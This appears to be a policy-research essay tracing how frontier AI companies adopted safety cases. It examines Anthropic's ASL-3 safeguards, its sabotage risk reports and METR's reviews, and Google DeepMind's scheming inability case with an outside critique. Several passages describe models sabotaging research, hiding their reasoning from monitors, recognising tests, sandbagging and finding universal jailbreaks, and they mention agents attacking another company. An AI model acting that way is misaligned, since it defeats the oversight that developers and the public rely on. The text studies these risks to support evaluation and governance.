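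These problems explain why Anthropic gave up fixed tests, but they don't fully explain what it chose instead. A company that only wanted flexibility could have tested less often and let its staff update the triggers without asking the board. Anthropic started testing less often, but it also required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. The most natural source for that requirement is the safety-case tradition, which Anthropic credits.

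Buhl and colleagues also value safety cases for their flexibility. They cite Anthropic's 2024 policy, so their finished paper cannot have prompted the policy. The two groups may have exchanged ideas beforehand or run into the same problem.

Google DeepMind's use of the term is harder to trace. Its first framework came out ten weeks after Clymer and colleagues' paper and three days before the article in *Science*. Google DeepMind cited the UK guidance of 2023, ARC Evals' scheme, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. It also thanked METR (formerly ARC Evals) for its expertise on "Responsible Capability Scaling", which it summarized as identifying dangerous levels of capability, detecting when models reach them, planning protections in advance, and involving outsiders where appropriate. The summary does not mention safety cases, and Google DeepMind did not credit anyone for the term.

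"Safety case" is the standard engineering term, unlike "affirmative case". According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases are a recognized best practice in the UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. British safety engineering is therefore at least as plausible a source of the wording as the new papers on AI.

Neither company claims to have invented the method, so it came from outside both. The advocates probably helped bring it to Anthropic's attention, given the company's wording and the number of recent proposals. For Google DeepMind's first framework, there is too little evidence to tell whether the source was the advocates or the older industries.

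### How far outside were the advocates?

Some of the advocates had known the companies' leaders for years. In 2018, Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, wrote a paper with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano about having AI systems debate each other. Christiano later helped develop the framework behind Anthropic's first policy, and Irving wrote about safety cases for the UK AI Safety Institute. That same year, David Krueger co-wrote a paper with Shane Legg, one of the leaders Google DeepMind later named in its first framework. Krueger later co-wrote both Clymer and colleagues' proposal and *Affirmative safety*. These papers show that the people knew each other, but not that anyone passed on a request for safety cases.

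Joslyn Barnhart is a closer link between the outside advocates and Google DeepMind. She co-wrote the 2023 proposal by Markus Anderljung and others that Clymer and colleagues found too vague. She and Anderljung also co-wrote a 2024 paper on what AI developers should report. Google DeepMind thanked her in its first framework and named her as one of the five people who developed the second. Anderljung was also a co-author of Buhl and colleagues' paper.

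Ideas also moved from the companies to the researchers. Buhl and colleagues borrowed their definition of catastrophic risk from a 2023 paper led by Toby Shevlane, whom Google DeepMind thanked in its first framework. They modeled their sketch of a safety case on the companies' existing policies, and suggested that the reports companies publish with new models arguably already contain inability arguments. They thought a first safety case could simply spell out the reasoning implicit in those documents. They also cited the two companies' 2024 policies as signs of developers' interest in safety cases.

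Most of the advocates worked outside the AI companies, but they were less separate from company staff than the word "outside" suggests. People in a small field developed these ideas together, some at AI companies and others at universities, non-profits or government bodies. If company staff helped shape a proposal, the company's later agreement with it is weaker evidence that the policy meets an independent standard.

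### The release gate

The closest match between a policy and an earlier demand is the release gate that Google DeepMind adopted in February 2025, a few months after Buhl and colleagues had asked for one in a paper. They thanked Lewis Ho and Rohin Shah for feedback, and both had helped develop the first two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. So at least two of the five people who developed the February version knew about the paper, and probably about its main recommendation.

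That is the best evidence of contact for any of the three elements, but it doesn't show who influenced whom. Ho and Shah had already worked on the 2024 framework, which offered a similar gate as one option. Google DeepMind could have developed that option into a general rule without help. Ho and Shah might also have suggested the gate to Buhl and colleagues.

In its announcement, Google DeepMind said it had worked with experts in industry, academia and government since the first version, but it didn't name them. It explained the new procedure by saying that all critical capabilities "warrant this thorough mitigation process". The company could have arrived at this reason for applying the old option more widely without an outside source.

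The match is also incomplete, because Google DeepMind's gate did not at first cover restricted releases. In 2024, Anthropic credited safety-case methods but did not adopt a separate review of this kind. Even if the advocates influenced the companies, each company chose which of the advocates' demands to accept.

Coincidence is the least likely explanation for Google DeepMind's gate, given the timing and the shared contacts. The evidence fits joint development at least as well as it fits the company accepting an outside demand.

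### Government commitments

Governments could also have pushed the companies toward this language. Anthropic said version 2.0 of its policy helped satisfy the voluntary commitments it made to the White House in 2023 and those it made in Seoul in May 2024. According to Buhl and colleagues, the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in 2025. Google DeepMind released its revised framework shortly before that summit, and its announcement called the Seoul commitments an important step.

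The Seoul commitments do not explain well why companies chose safety cases, though they did give companies a reason to publish something by a deadline. METR observed in August 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published detailed policies before Seoul. Google DeepMind's already included the term "safety case". METR says the companies promised to evaluate their models for severe risks and apply the necessary protections, which a company can do without writing a safety case. If Seoul had led companies to safety cases, the practice should have spread widely, but a written safety case was not among the common elements METR later found in twelve companies' policies.

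The UK AI Safety Institute is a stronger candidate because it worked directly on safety cases. But Irving's work there overlapped with Buhl and Schuett's, so any influence from the institute would be partly the advocates' influence.

The law has since become a more plausible cause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company with such duties has reason to document its safety work regardless of what researchers ask for. But the EU code came out in July 2025, after Anthropic and Google DeepMind had adopted the language, so it can only help explain later revisions.

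### OpenAI's later turn to safety cases

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it had signed the Seoul commitments and could read the same papers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behavior) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, partly to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It was also responding to early signs that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

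On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This is weaker than requiring a safety case. OpenAI said the documents would ideally reach that standard, but called it an "aspirational north star" because a model's complexity makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes OpenAI had introduced.

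Under the September guidelines, training runs must pass a review, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another team member looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Any one of the senior reviewers, who include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

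OpenAI's dissent report resembles the opposing "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues had proposed two and a half years earlier, except that someone inside the company writes it instead of an outside expert. OpenAI may have taken the idea from them, but appointing a critic is an obvious remedy for overconfidence, so it may also have thought of it independently. Like Anthropic, OpenAI described safety cases as a practice of other safety-critical industries.

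Clymer and colleagues' paper had been public for more than two years when OpenAI called for this documentation, within three months of a serious incident involving its own agents. The papers and the Seoul commitments were evidently not enough by themselves to prompt this. Once OpenAI wanted a stricter process, the advocates' work may have given it a method. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic in 2024, after the company found its fixed tests hard to work with.

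This is only one comparison, and OpenAI differs from the other two companies in many ways. But the comparison makes the contacts at Google DeepMind look more important, because the company did not cite an incident or a failure of its old rules when it introduced its release gate.

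## What Anthropic did under the requirement, 2024 to early 2026

Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under ASL-2 protections, its baseline. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released that February, did somewhat better than earlier models on practice tasks related to biological weapons, but Anthropic judged it far enough below the weapons threshold to need no further protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic released its next top model, Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3 because the company could not rule out that the model needed those protections.

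### A score just under the limit

One piece of evidence was a trial with human participants. Anthropic ran such trials because a quiz score doesn't show whether a model helps a weapon-maker more than the internet does. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, while the other could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

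*Claude 4*, a set of technical notes on the release, reports that the internet group scored 25% on average and the Claude group 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had set the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8, so the model passed by this measure.

The ratio was very imprecise because each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. If the internet group had averaged 22%, the same Claude score would have exceeded the limit. At 36%, no model could have exceeded it, because even a perfect score would have been less than 2.8 times as high.

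Other results were mixed. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that expert testers saw "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the process. But Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 made critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on short computational biology tasks. Some outside testers nevertheless told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

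The next month, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined whether such tests measure how much a model could help amateurs develop these weapons. A written plan covers only part of the work, and a grader cannot tell from it whether the person could carry it out.

Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Its ratio of 2.53 was under the limit of 2.8, but being under the limit was not enough to show that.

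### Did the default change the decision?

Opus 4 is a less clear example than it first appears. Anthropic had already decided, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It might therefore have applied them even if Opus 4 had scored much lower.

But Anthropic prepared the protections early because of the rule. It wanted them ready before the policy might require them, and it had published an outline of them in October 2024, when the rule took effect. Without the protections, it would have had to restrict Opus 4 or find interim measures that gave the same assurance. The rule therefore probably changed how Anthropic protected the model, though there is no public evidence that it delayed the release.

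Anthropic presented the decision as more cautious than its policy required. Its public announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, called the step proactive and noted that the policy lets Anthropic use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. But the announcement also restated the rule that the protections are compulsory unless Anthropic has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, and Anthropic had not determined this for Opus 4. It reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

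Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that check what users ask and what Claude answers. They use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. The security program had more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4, released the same day, did not come close to needing ASL-3.

### The case for the new protections

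The policy also required Anthropic to show that its protections were good enough. A redacted version of its argument, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), contains most of the parts of a safety case:

1. A non-expert trying to build one of these weapons would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months.
2. To get them, the person would need a "universal" jailbreak, one that works for most questions on the subject without making the answers much worse.
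3. The classifiers make such jailbreaks hard to find.
4. If someone does find one, Anthropic will probably learn of it and fix the problem quickly.
5. Other routes, such as stealing the weights or abusing a trusted customer's access, are unlikely to succeed.

For the third step, Anthropic relied partly on a public challenge to get an earlier version of the system to answer eight questions. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first question, only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. The questions were about chemical weapons, but the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. The production classifiers were also smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the deployed system might be less robust.

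Automated tests partly addressed this doubt. Anthropic used attacks that outside testers had tried against an early version. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for a predecessor that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, so it let through about a quarter as many.

Anthropic also tested how much a jailbreak would help someone. Eight people who used the protected model with a jailbreak developed by an expert did no better than eight people with only the internet. Another eight who used an unprotected model did significantly better than both groups. This suggests that a successful jailbreak can make a model's answers much less useful. But the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would have the same effect.

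For the fourth step, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of known attacks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. The company also offered up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. It expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. If those days were scattered, they would give an attacker little continuous help, but several weeks in a row could be long enough for the kind of project described in the first step.

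Anthropic's interpretation of its own standard leaves the most room for doubt. The policy required protections that were robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic did not think it could reliably quantify the risk, so it interpreted the requirement as identifying the most likely paths to harm and placing "significant obstacles" in them. A significant obstacle can still leave a determined attacker a fair chance of success. Anthropic acknowledged that a stricter reading was possible, but argued that the burdens would be out of proportion to the benefits.

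Anthropic also acknowledged that the protections are weaker against someone who needs only a little help. Readers can't judge how large this gap in the argument is, because Anthropic kept the details of its threat models private to avoid helping attackers. Outside biosecurity experts contributed to those threat models, but Anthropic names no outside reviewer who assessed the whole argument.

### The promise to define ASL-4

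The release of Opus 4 drew attention to Anthropic's 2023 promise to define each safety level in advance, which the company had dropped in March 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released the model without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the safety levels worked.

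After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete included this reply but pointed out that the original promise also covered detailed warning-sign tests, which the policy still lacked. In the article, Obsolete also acknowledged that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy.

The missing tests mattered because Anthropic had to rule out the need for ASL-4 before releasing Opus 4. Without those tests, outsiders had less evidence for judging whether it had done so properly.

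The spokesperson rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, since the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That process makes changes deliberate, but the company can still lower a standard shortly before having to meet it, as it did with the ASL-3 security standard in the month it first applied that standard.

### What a case about sabotage would need

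In a 2024 post on Anthropic's research blog, *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, Roger Grosse repeated the promise to define ASL-4 and explored how a developer might justify using a model that could be capable of sabotage. The post was neither company policy nor a plan.

Grosse imagined a developer that can no longer make an inability argument. Its model might be able to undermine the company's work, behave differently during tests, or interfere with the systems that monitor it. The developer then faces a circular problem, because the model might also undermine the tests that are supposed to show it is safe. He sketched three ways out:

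- **Look inside the model.** The developer identifies internal patterns associated with deception or harmful plans and watches for them while the model runs. To check the method, one team secretly builds misaligned models and another tries to catch them. One difficulty is that a model may show the same patterns when it is only writing about a fictional villain.
- **Control the model.** The developer makes a control argument, limiting where people can use the model and having a more trusted model monitor its work. The developer may have to delay a release because its monitoring isn't accurate enough, even if it has almost no evidence that the model is dangerous.
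- **Study the incentives.** The developer examines whether a particular stage of training could have made the model malicious. This can rule out one cause of misalignment, but Grosse knew of no promising way to show in general that a model is not malicious.

The second approach rests on a formula. The chance that a model is misaligned and causes a catastrophe is the chance that it is misaligned multiplied by the chance that a misaligned model would cause one. If a developer puts the first chance at 10% and the second at 1%, the combined chance is 0.1%. A control argument assumes that the model is misaligned, so the developer can't use the 10% estimate to lower the risk and has to show that a 1% chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

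Grosse concluded that none of the three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. He did not specify how much risk would be acceptable, and he thought a complete case could run to hundreds of pages. One reader commented on *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* that their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would halve if companies routinely wrote and updated real safety cases of this quality. The reader did not expect that to happen in time.

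### A practice run

Anthropic attempted a real case the following year. Opus 4 had not reached the AI research threshold, so the policy did not yet require an affirmative case, and the company treated this one as practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) presented the result on 28 October as roughly the kind of case the policy would require. Samuel Bowman later wrote in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the work had taken six months and drawn on information from hundreds of people.

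In the full report, Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument begins with three claims about Opus 4:

| Claim | Type of argument | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work | Inability | Agreed |
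| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Inability | Mostly agreed, but wanted Anthropic to specify which tasks count as complex |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that remain stable from one conversation to the next | Trustworthiness | Mostly agreed, but found some of the evidence overstated |

Anthropic then considered nine ways sabotage might contribute to a catastrophe, including slowing safety research, corrupting the training data of later models, and distorting decisions inside a government. For each, it assessed how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, the model's apparent goals, Anthropic's chances of catching sabotage, and other obstacles specific to that route.

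Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". Its staff did not understand the nine routes well enough to agree on a probability, so it gave none. Bowman and colleagues avoided the term "safety case" in the title because they were describing the existing risk, not claiming to have reduced it to a level set in advance.

The title is honest, but an affirmative case also had to argue that the risk was acceptable. A reader who accepts that the risk is very low still doesn't know whether Anthropic would have found twice that risk acceptable.

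The argument was also likely to stop holding soon. Anthropic relied on the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security that were incomplete. It warned that the risk could increase substantially if any one of these protections became much weaker, and it expected fairly soon to have models capable of subverting many of its tests and safeguards. By the time it published the report, it had already released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover.

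### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR had begun its outside review on 20 August, and Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote an internal one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was very low, overall and for each of the nine routes. METR had access to the unredacted report, the draft internal review and other private evidence, and found the redactions reasonable.

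The review also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Models like Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's monitors and testers read this text for signs of bad intentions. The text becomes less reliable if training penalizes a model for what it writes there, because the model may learn to leave things out. Anthropic at first told METR that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

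Grosse had anticipated the problem in 2024. His imaginary developers avoided training a model against any measurement they would later need for a safety case. Anthropic had no such strict rule for Opus 4, but it moved away from this kind of training with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems. Three remained in the final version:

- The model might pursue misaligned goals without writing any reasoning about them, so finding nothing suspicious in the text was weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed.
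- It might recognize that it was being tested without giving any visible sign, which would make its good behavior in the tests less informative.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, including interference with safety research. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell how much protection the model's limited abilities provide.

METR did not think these problems changed the conclusion, mainly because of experience with earlier models and the model's limited abilities. It therefore relied on much the same evidence as Anthropic, and that evidence would weaken as models improved.

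METR was also limited in what it could verify and disclose. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its questions, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR had to keep the company's answers to its list of basic assumptions private, and Anthropic could inspect the review for confidential information before publication. METR said that Anthropic made no changes to the text and that the process did not affect its conclusions.

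Despite these limits, the review was substantive. In *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, an outside commentator wrote that the report was the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case" for a model. The commentator found the report's conclusion unsurprising but thought it set an important precedent.

### Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. On 10 February 2026, it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had determined that the model did not cross the AI research threshold, so the policy did not require an affirmative case. But it also said that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

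The promise partly avoided this problem, because it is easier to tell whether a model clearly exceeds Opus 4.5 than whether it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic could start writing reports before determining whether a model could fully automate that work.

It is less clear that Anthropic applied its own default. A company can sincerely believe that a model is below a threshold without being able to show it. For Opus 4 and biological weapons, Anthropic left open whether the model had crossed the threshold and applied the stronger protections. For Opus 4.6 and AI research, it decided the question in its own favor but admitted that the decision was partly subjective.

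ASL-3 security had been in place since Opus 4, so the affirmative case was the only new requirement at stake. Anthropic voluntarily published a sabotage report with much of the substance of an affirmative case, but no rule made deployment depend on it. The formal finding therefore still mattered. A compulsory case would have had to argue that the risk was acceptable, probably before deployment, and it could have stopped a release.

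METR (2026) published its review of this report on 12 March. Anthropic had given METR five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. According to the newsletter SavvyMonk, METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR was concerned that the model might recognize tests, and it noted some misaligned behavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR expected the public version to change accordingly. In May, METR also reviewed Anthropic's separate argument about the risks of automated AI research, which covered Opus 4.6.

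Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February, two weeks after publishing the report. The old requirement for an affirmative case had not yet become binding for Opus 4.6.

### The five tests

| Test | Opus 4 protections, May 2025 | Pilot report, October 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Pass: Anthropic could not clear the model, so it used stronger protections | Does not apply: the report was for practice | Doubtful: Anthropic cleared the model on partly subjective grounds |
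| Timing | Unknown: the public report is dated only by month | Fail as a release case: it came five months after the release | Unknown for the internal version |
| Argument | Pass, although the threat models are private | Pass, although it does not set an acceptable level of risk | Probably pass: SavvyMonk describes an argument that discloses gaps in monitoring |
| Outside check | Partial: outsiders attacked the safeguards, but no named outsider reviewed the whole case | Pass, with limits on what METR could verify | Pass on access, but METR published after the release |
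| Consequence | Pass: the need for a showing led to new safeguards | Pass: the work contributed to changes in training | Unknown: Anthropic revised the report, but no change to a safeguard or release is public |

The pilot report passes on consequence, but that judgment depends on Anthropic's own account. Bowman and colleagues say the drafting and the two reviews supported changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The link is plausible because METR's questions exposed the problem, but Anthropic may already have been planning some of those changes.

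Anthropic could treat Opus 4 as dangerous by default and still release it, because it had a set of protections ready. A model that Anthropic could neither clear nor adequately protect would be a harder test, but none of the three episodes involved one.

Timing is the easiest gap for Anthropic to close. It could publish the dates when the decision-makers received each report and approved the release, without disclosing anything about weapons, security or training methods.

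## What Google DeepMind did, and an outside review of its published safety case

Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case only when a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL). The company concluded that none of its main 2025 Gemini models had reached one, and its launch documents mostly report test results. But in May 2025 its researchers published a detailed safety case on whether a Gemini model could cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend).

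### What Google published with each model

Several Gemini models have reached an alert threshold, the early warning that Google sets below a CCL.

| Model | Result | Main public document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reached the cyberattack alert threshold, but not the CCL | A model card, with a fuller technical report to follow |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; Google at first could not rule out the weapons CCL | Google summarized the result in its Gemini 3 Pro report |
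| Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the cyberattack alert threshold, but no CCL | A separate report under the framework, November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reached the cyberattack alert threshold, but not the CCL | A model card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google could not rule out various thresholds | A 217-page report, October 2026 |

The results for the first three models come from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Those for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from a third-party record, ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. In July 2026, Google DeepMind still listed only Gemini 3 Pro under the safety reports on its website.

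In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. Until then, people using the preview had to rely on the card.

Deep Think came closest to triggering the safety-case rule. Google labels a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" when the evidence is inconclusive, and adds protections accordingly. In its later account of Deep Think, Google said further analysis had satisfied it that the model was below the CCL, but did not mention a safety case. Google may have finished that analysis before general release, the point at which the rule applied, or it may have read the rule as covering only models that had definitely reached the CCL.

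Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the newest of these models in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google first gave it to trusted cyber defenders and was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access. Google published an explanation of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October, almost two weeks after the announcement. The internal assessment may have been ready much earlier.

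By then, the documentation was long enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed its 217 pages but found them frustrating because they often gave scores without enough context to interpret them. A safety case is supposed to prevent this by connecting each result to a claim. He also accused Google of switching between two older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead.

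### The argument for releasing Gemini 3 Pro

The Gemini 3 Pro report contains an inability argument for each kind of misuse, although Google does not present it as a safety case. The argument about cyberattacks is the most interesting because the model had triggered the alert. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google counted them to be cautious.

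Google then relied on 13 new challenges that simulated complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro could not finish any of them, and Google concluded from these preliminary results that the model was below the CCL. On the earlier challenges, Google gave the model 75 attempts at each and counted one success as a solution. If it did the same for the new set, 75 failures on a challenge would rule out success rates above about 4%, whereas the ten attempts in Anthropic's early tests could only rule out rates above 26%.

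But the CCL concerns how much a model helps an attacker, and a person could take over at the stages where the model gets stuck. Google reasoned that automating even part of the key skills could make attacks cheaper. Its specialists reviewed the results and judged that solving 11 of 12 hard skill tests falls short of the CCL, but Google doesn't explain why in much detail.

The result for weapons is hard to compare with the earlier one because Google had changed its method. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached, although it did better on some biology questions and about as well on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The new method focuses more directly on the extra harm a model might cause in the real world. It may be a better measure, but readers can't tell how much it contributed to the different result.

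Outside groups also used their own methods to test an earlier version of the model, which Google considered similar enough to the final one. Google did not name most of these groups. It approved the launch through its "internal decision making processes" and did not name the people or body responsible.

### The scheming safety case

Mary Phuong and other Google DeepMind researchers wrote the scheming case. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out its structure before criticizing it. The top claim is that a model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The researchers did not try to prove that Gemini has good goals. They argued in two steps that it could not yet do severe harm with bad ones:

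1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting it runs in. The researchers were mainly concerned with a model that Google uses internally and that might sabotage code, research or the company's decisions.

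They decided how much stealth an AI would need by analogy with employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI watched at least as closely would need the stealth of those few people to succeed. "Unable" therefore means unable to get past a certain level of oversight, and the conclusion depends on that oversight being in place as well as on the AI's limited abilities.

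For the second step, the researchers used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In the stealth tests, the model had to achieve an objective without arousing suspicion. In the situational awareness tests, it had to recognize facts about its own circumstances and act on them to complete a task.

The researchers used a different argument for each ability to get from low scores to a conclusion of inability. For stealth, they compared the model with human participants. If the tests capture the stealth that real sabotage would require, and the model does worse than people, it does not have top human-level stealth. For situational awareness, they set a pass rate and argued that a model below it lacks even the basic ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most demanding stealth tests and failed most of the situational awareness tests. The researchers called the models they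 tested "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming.

Requiring two abilities makes the case stronger, at least in theory. If the researchers were 90% sure that Gemini lacked stealth and 90% sure that it lacked situational awareness, and the two judgments were independent, they could be 99% sure that it lacked at least one. But a model that deliberately underperformed could mislead them on both sets of tests, and the second set would then add little. The argument depends just as much on its first step, that a model needs both abilities. If the researchers were only 80% sure of that, their confidence in the whole argument would fall to about 79%.

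### How the outside review worked

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Barrett and colleagues mostly belonged to the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a volunteer-style research program. Two co-authors came from City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. Their paper appeared as a preprint in April 2026 and later at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

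They used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining safety cases that their co-author Robin Bloomfield helped develop. Reviewers look for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a step in the argument if true. The author should resolve each defeater, or estimate the risk it leaves and explain why that risk is acceptable. No credible doubt that could change the conclusion should remain.

The reviewers first read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then modeled the system, worked out ways it could cause severe harm, and checked the logic and the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases arguing that the safety case did not justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to correct for the authors' natural bias in favor of their own case.

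Google DeepMind had limited involvement in the review. Phuong explained the intended meaning of the top claim before the project began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers worked from public documents, so some of the gaps they found may be in what Google DeepMind published rather than in what it knew. METR, by contrast, had seen unredacted material when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports.

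### Does a saboteur need exceptional stealth?

The most damaging objection is to the first step, because a low stealth score would give little reassurance if a model could cause severe harm without top human-level stealth. Barrett and colleagues gave two examples in which ordinary oversight failed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

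Neither example fits perfectly. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. By that definition, the Knight Capital loss was not severe. Both incidents were also accidents. Companies make so many changes that a bad one occasionally gets through, but this doesn't mean that a clumsy saboteur could get one through on purpose.

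But an AI system might get many more chances than a human saboteur. Suppose each harmful change had a one in 10,000 chance of passing review and causing a disaster. After 10,000 changes, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%, assuming nobody noticed the failed attempts and shut the model down. The risk therefore depends heavily on the quality of oversight, but the safety case contains little detail on who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or which systems the model could reach.

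It isn't clear whether "internal deployment" means deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A model that helps maintain Chrome or Google Cloud could do far more damage than one confined to a research team.

The evidence that a model needs situational awareness was also weaker than it appeared. Google DeepMind cited two papers as showing expert consensus. The reviewers thought the papers supported the view that situational awareness matters for deliberate scheming, but not that scheming requires a particular minimum level of it. One of the papers also discusses alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

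### What low scores can establish

The sixteen tests overlap, so they provide less independent evidence than sixteen distinct tests would. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice and remove a limit on what it could do, and counted only about three distinct tests. A model might also fail a test because it gives up easily or handles its tools badly, even if it understands its situation.

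Only two of the five stealth tests gave the reviewers meaningful evidence that Gemini lacked stealth. Two others gave weak evidence against this claim. In one of those, models influenced people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time, although the reviewers thought this measured persuasion more than stealth. The comparison with human performance was also weak, because few people had taken the tests and their results varied a lot.

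Most of the tests examined the model nearly by itself, but an employee might use it with memory, internal documents and access to company systems. Such a setup can give the model the situational awareness it lacks. For example, a prompt might describe the company's security arrangements, so the model would not have to discover them. The reviewers described a realistic deployment with eleven components and judged that the tests covered only one, the language model itself.

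They did not claim that the tests were useless. Their judgment depended on how much the researchers wanted to conclude from them.

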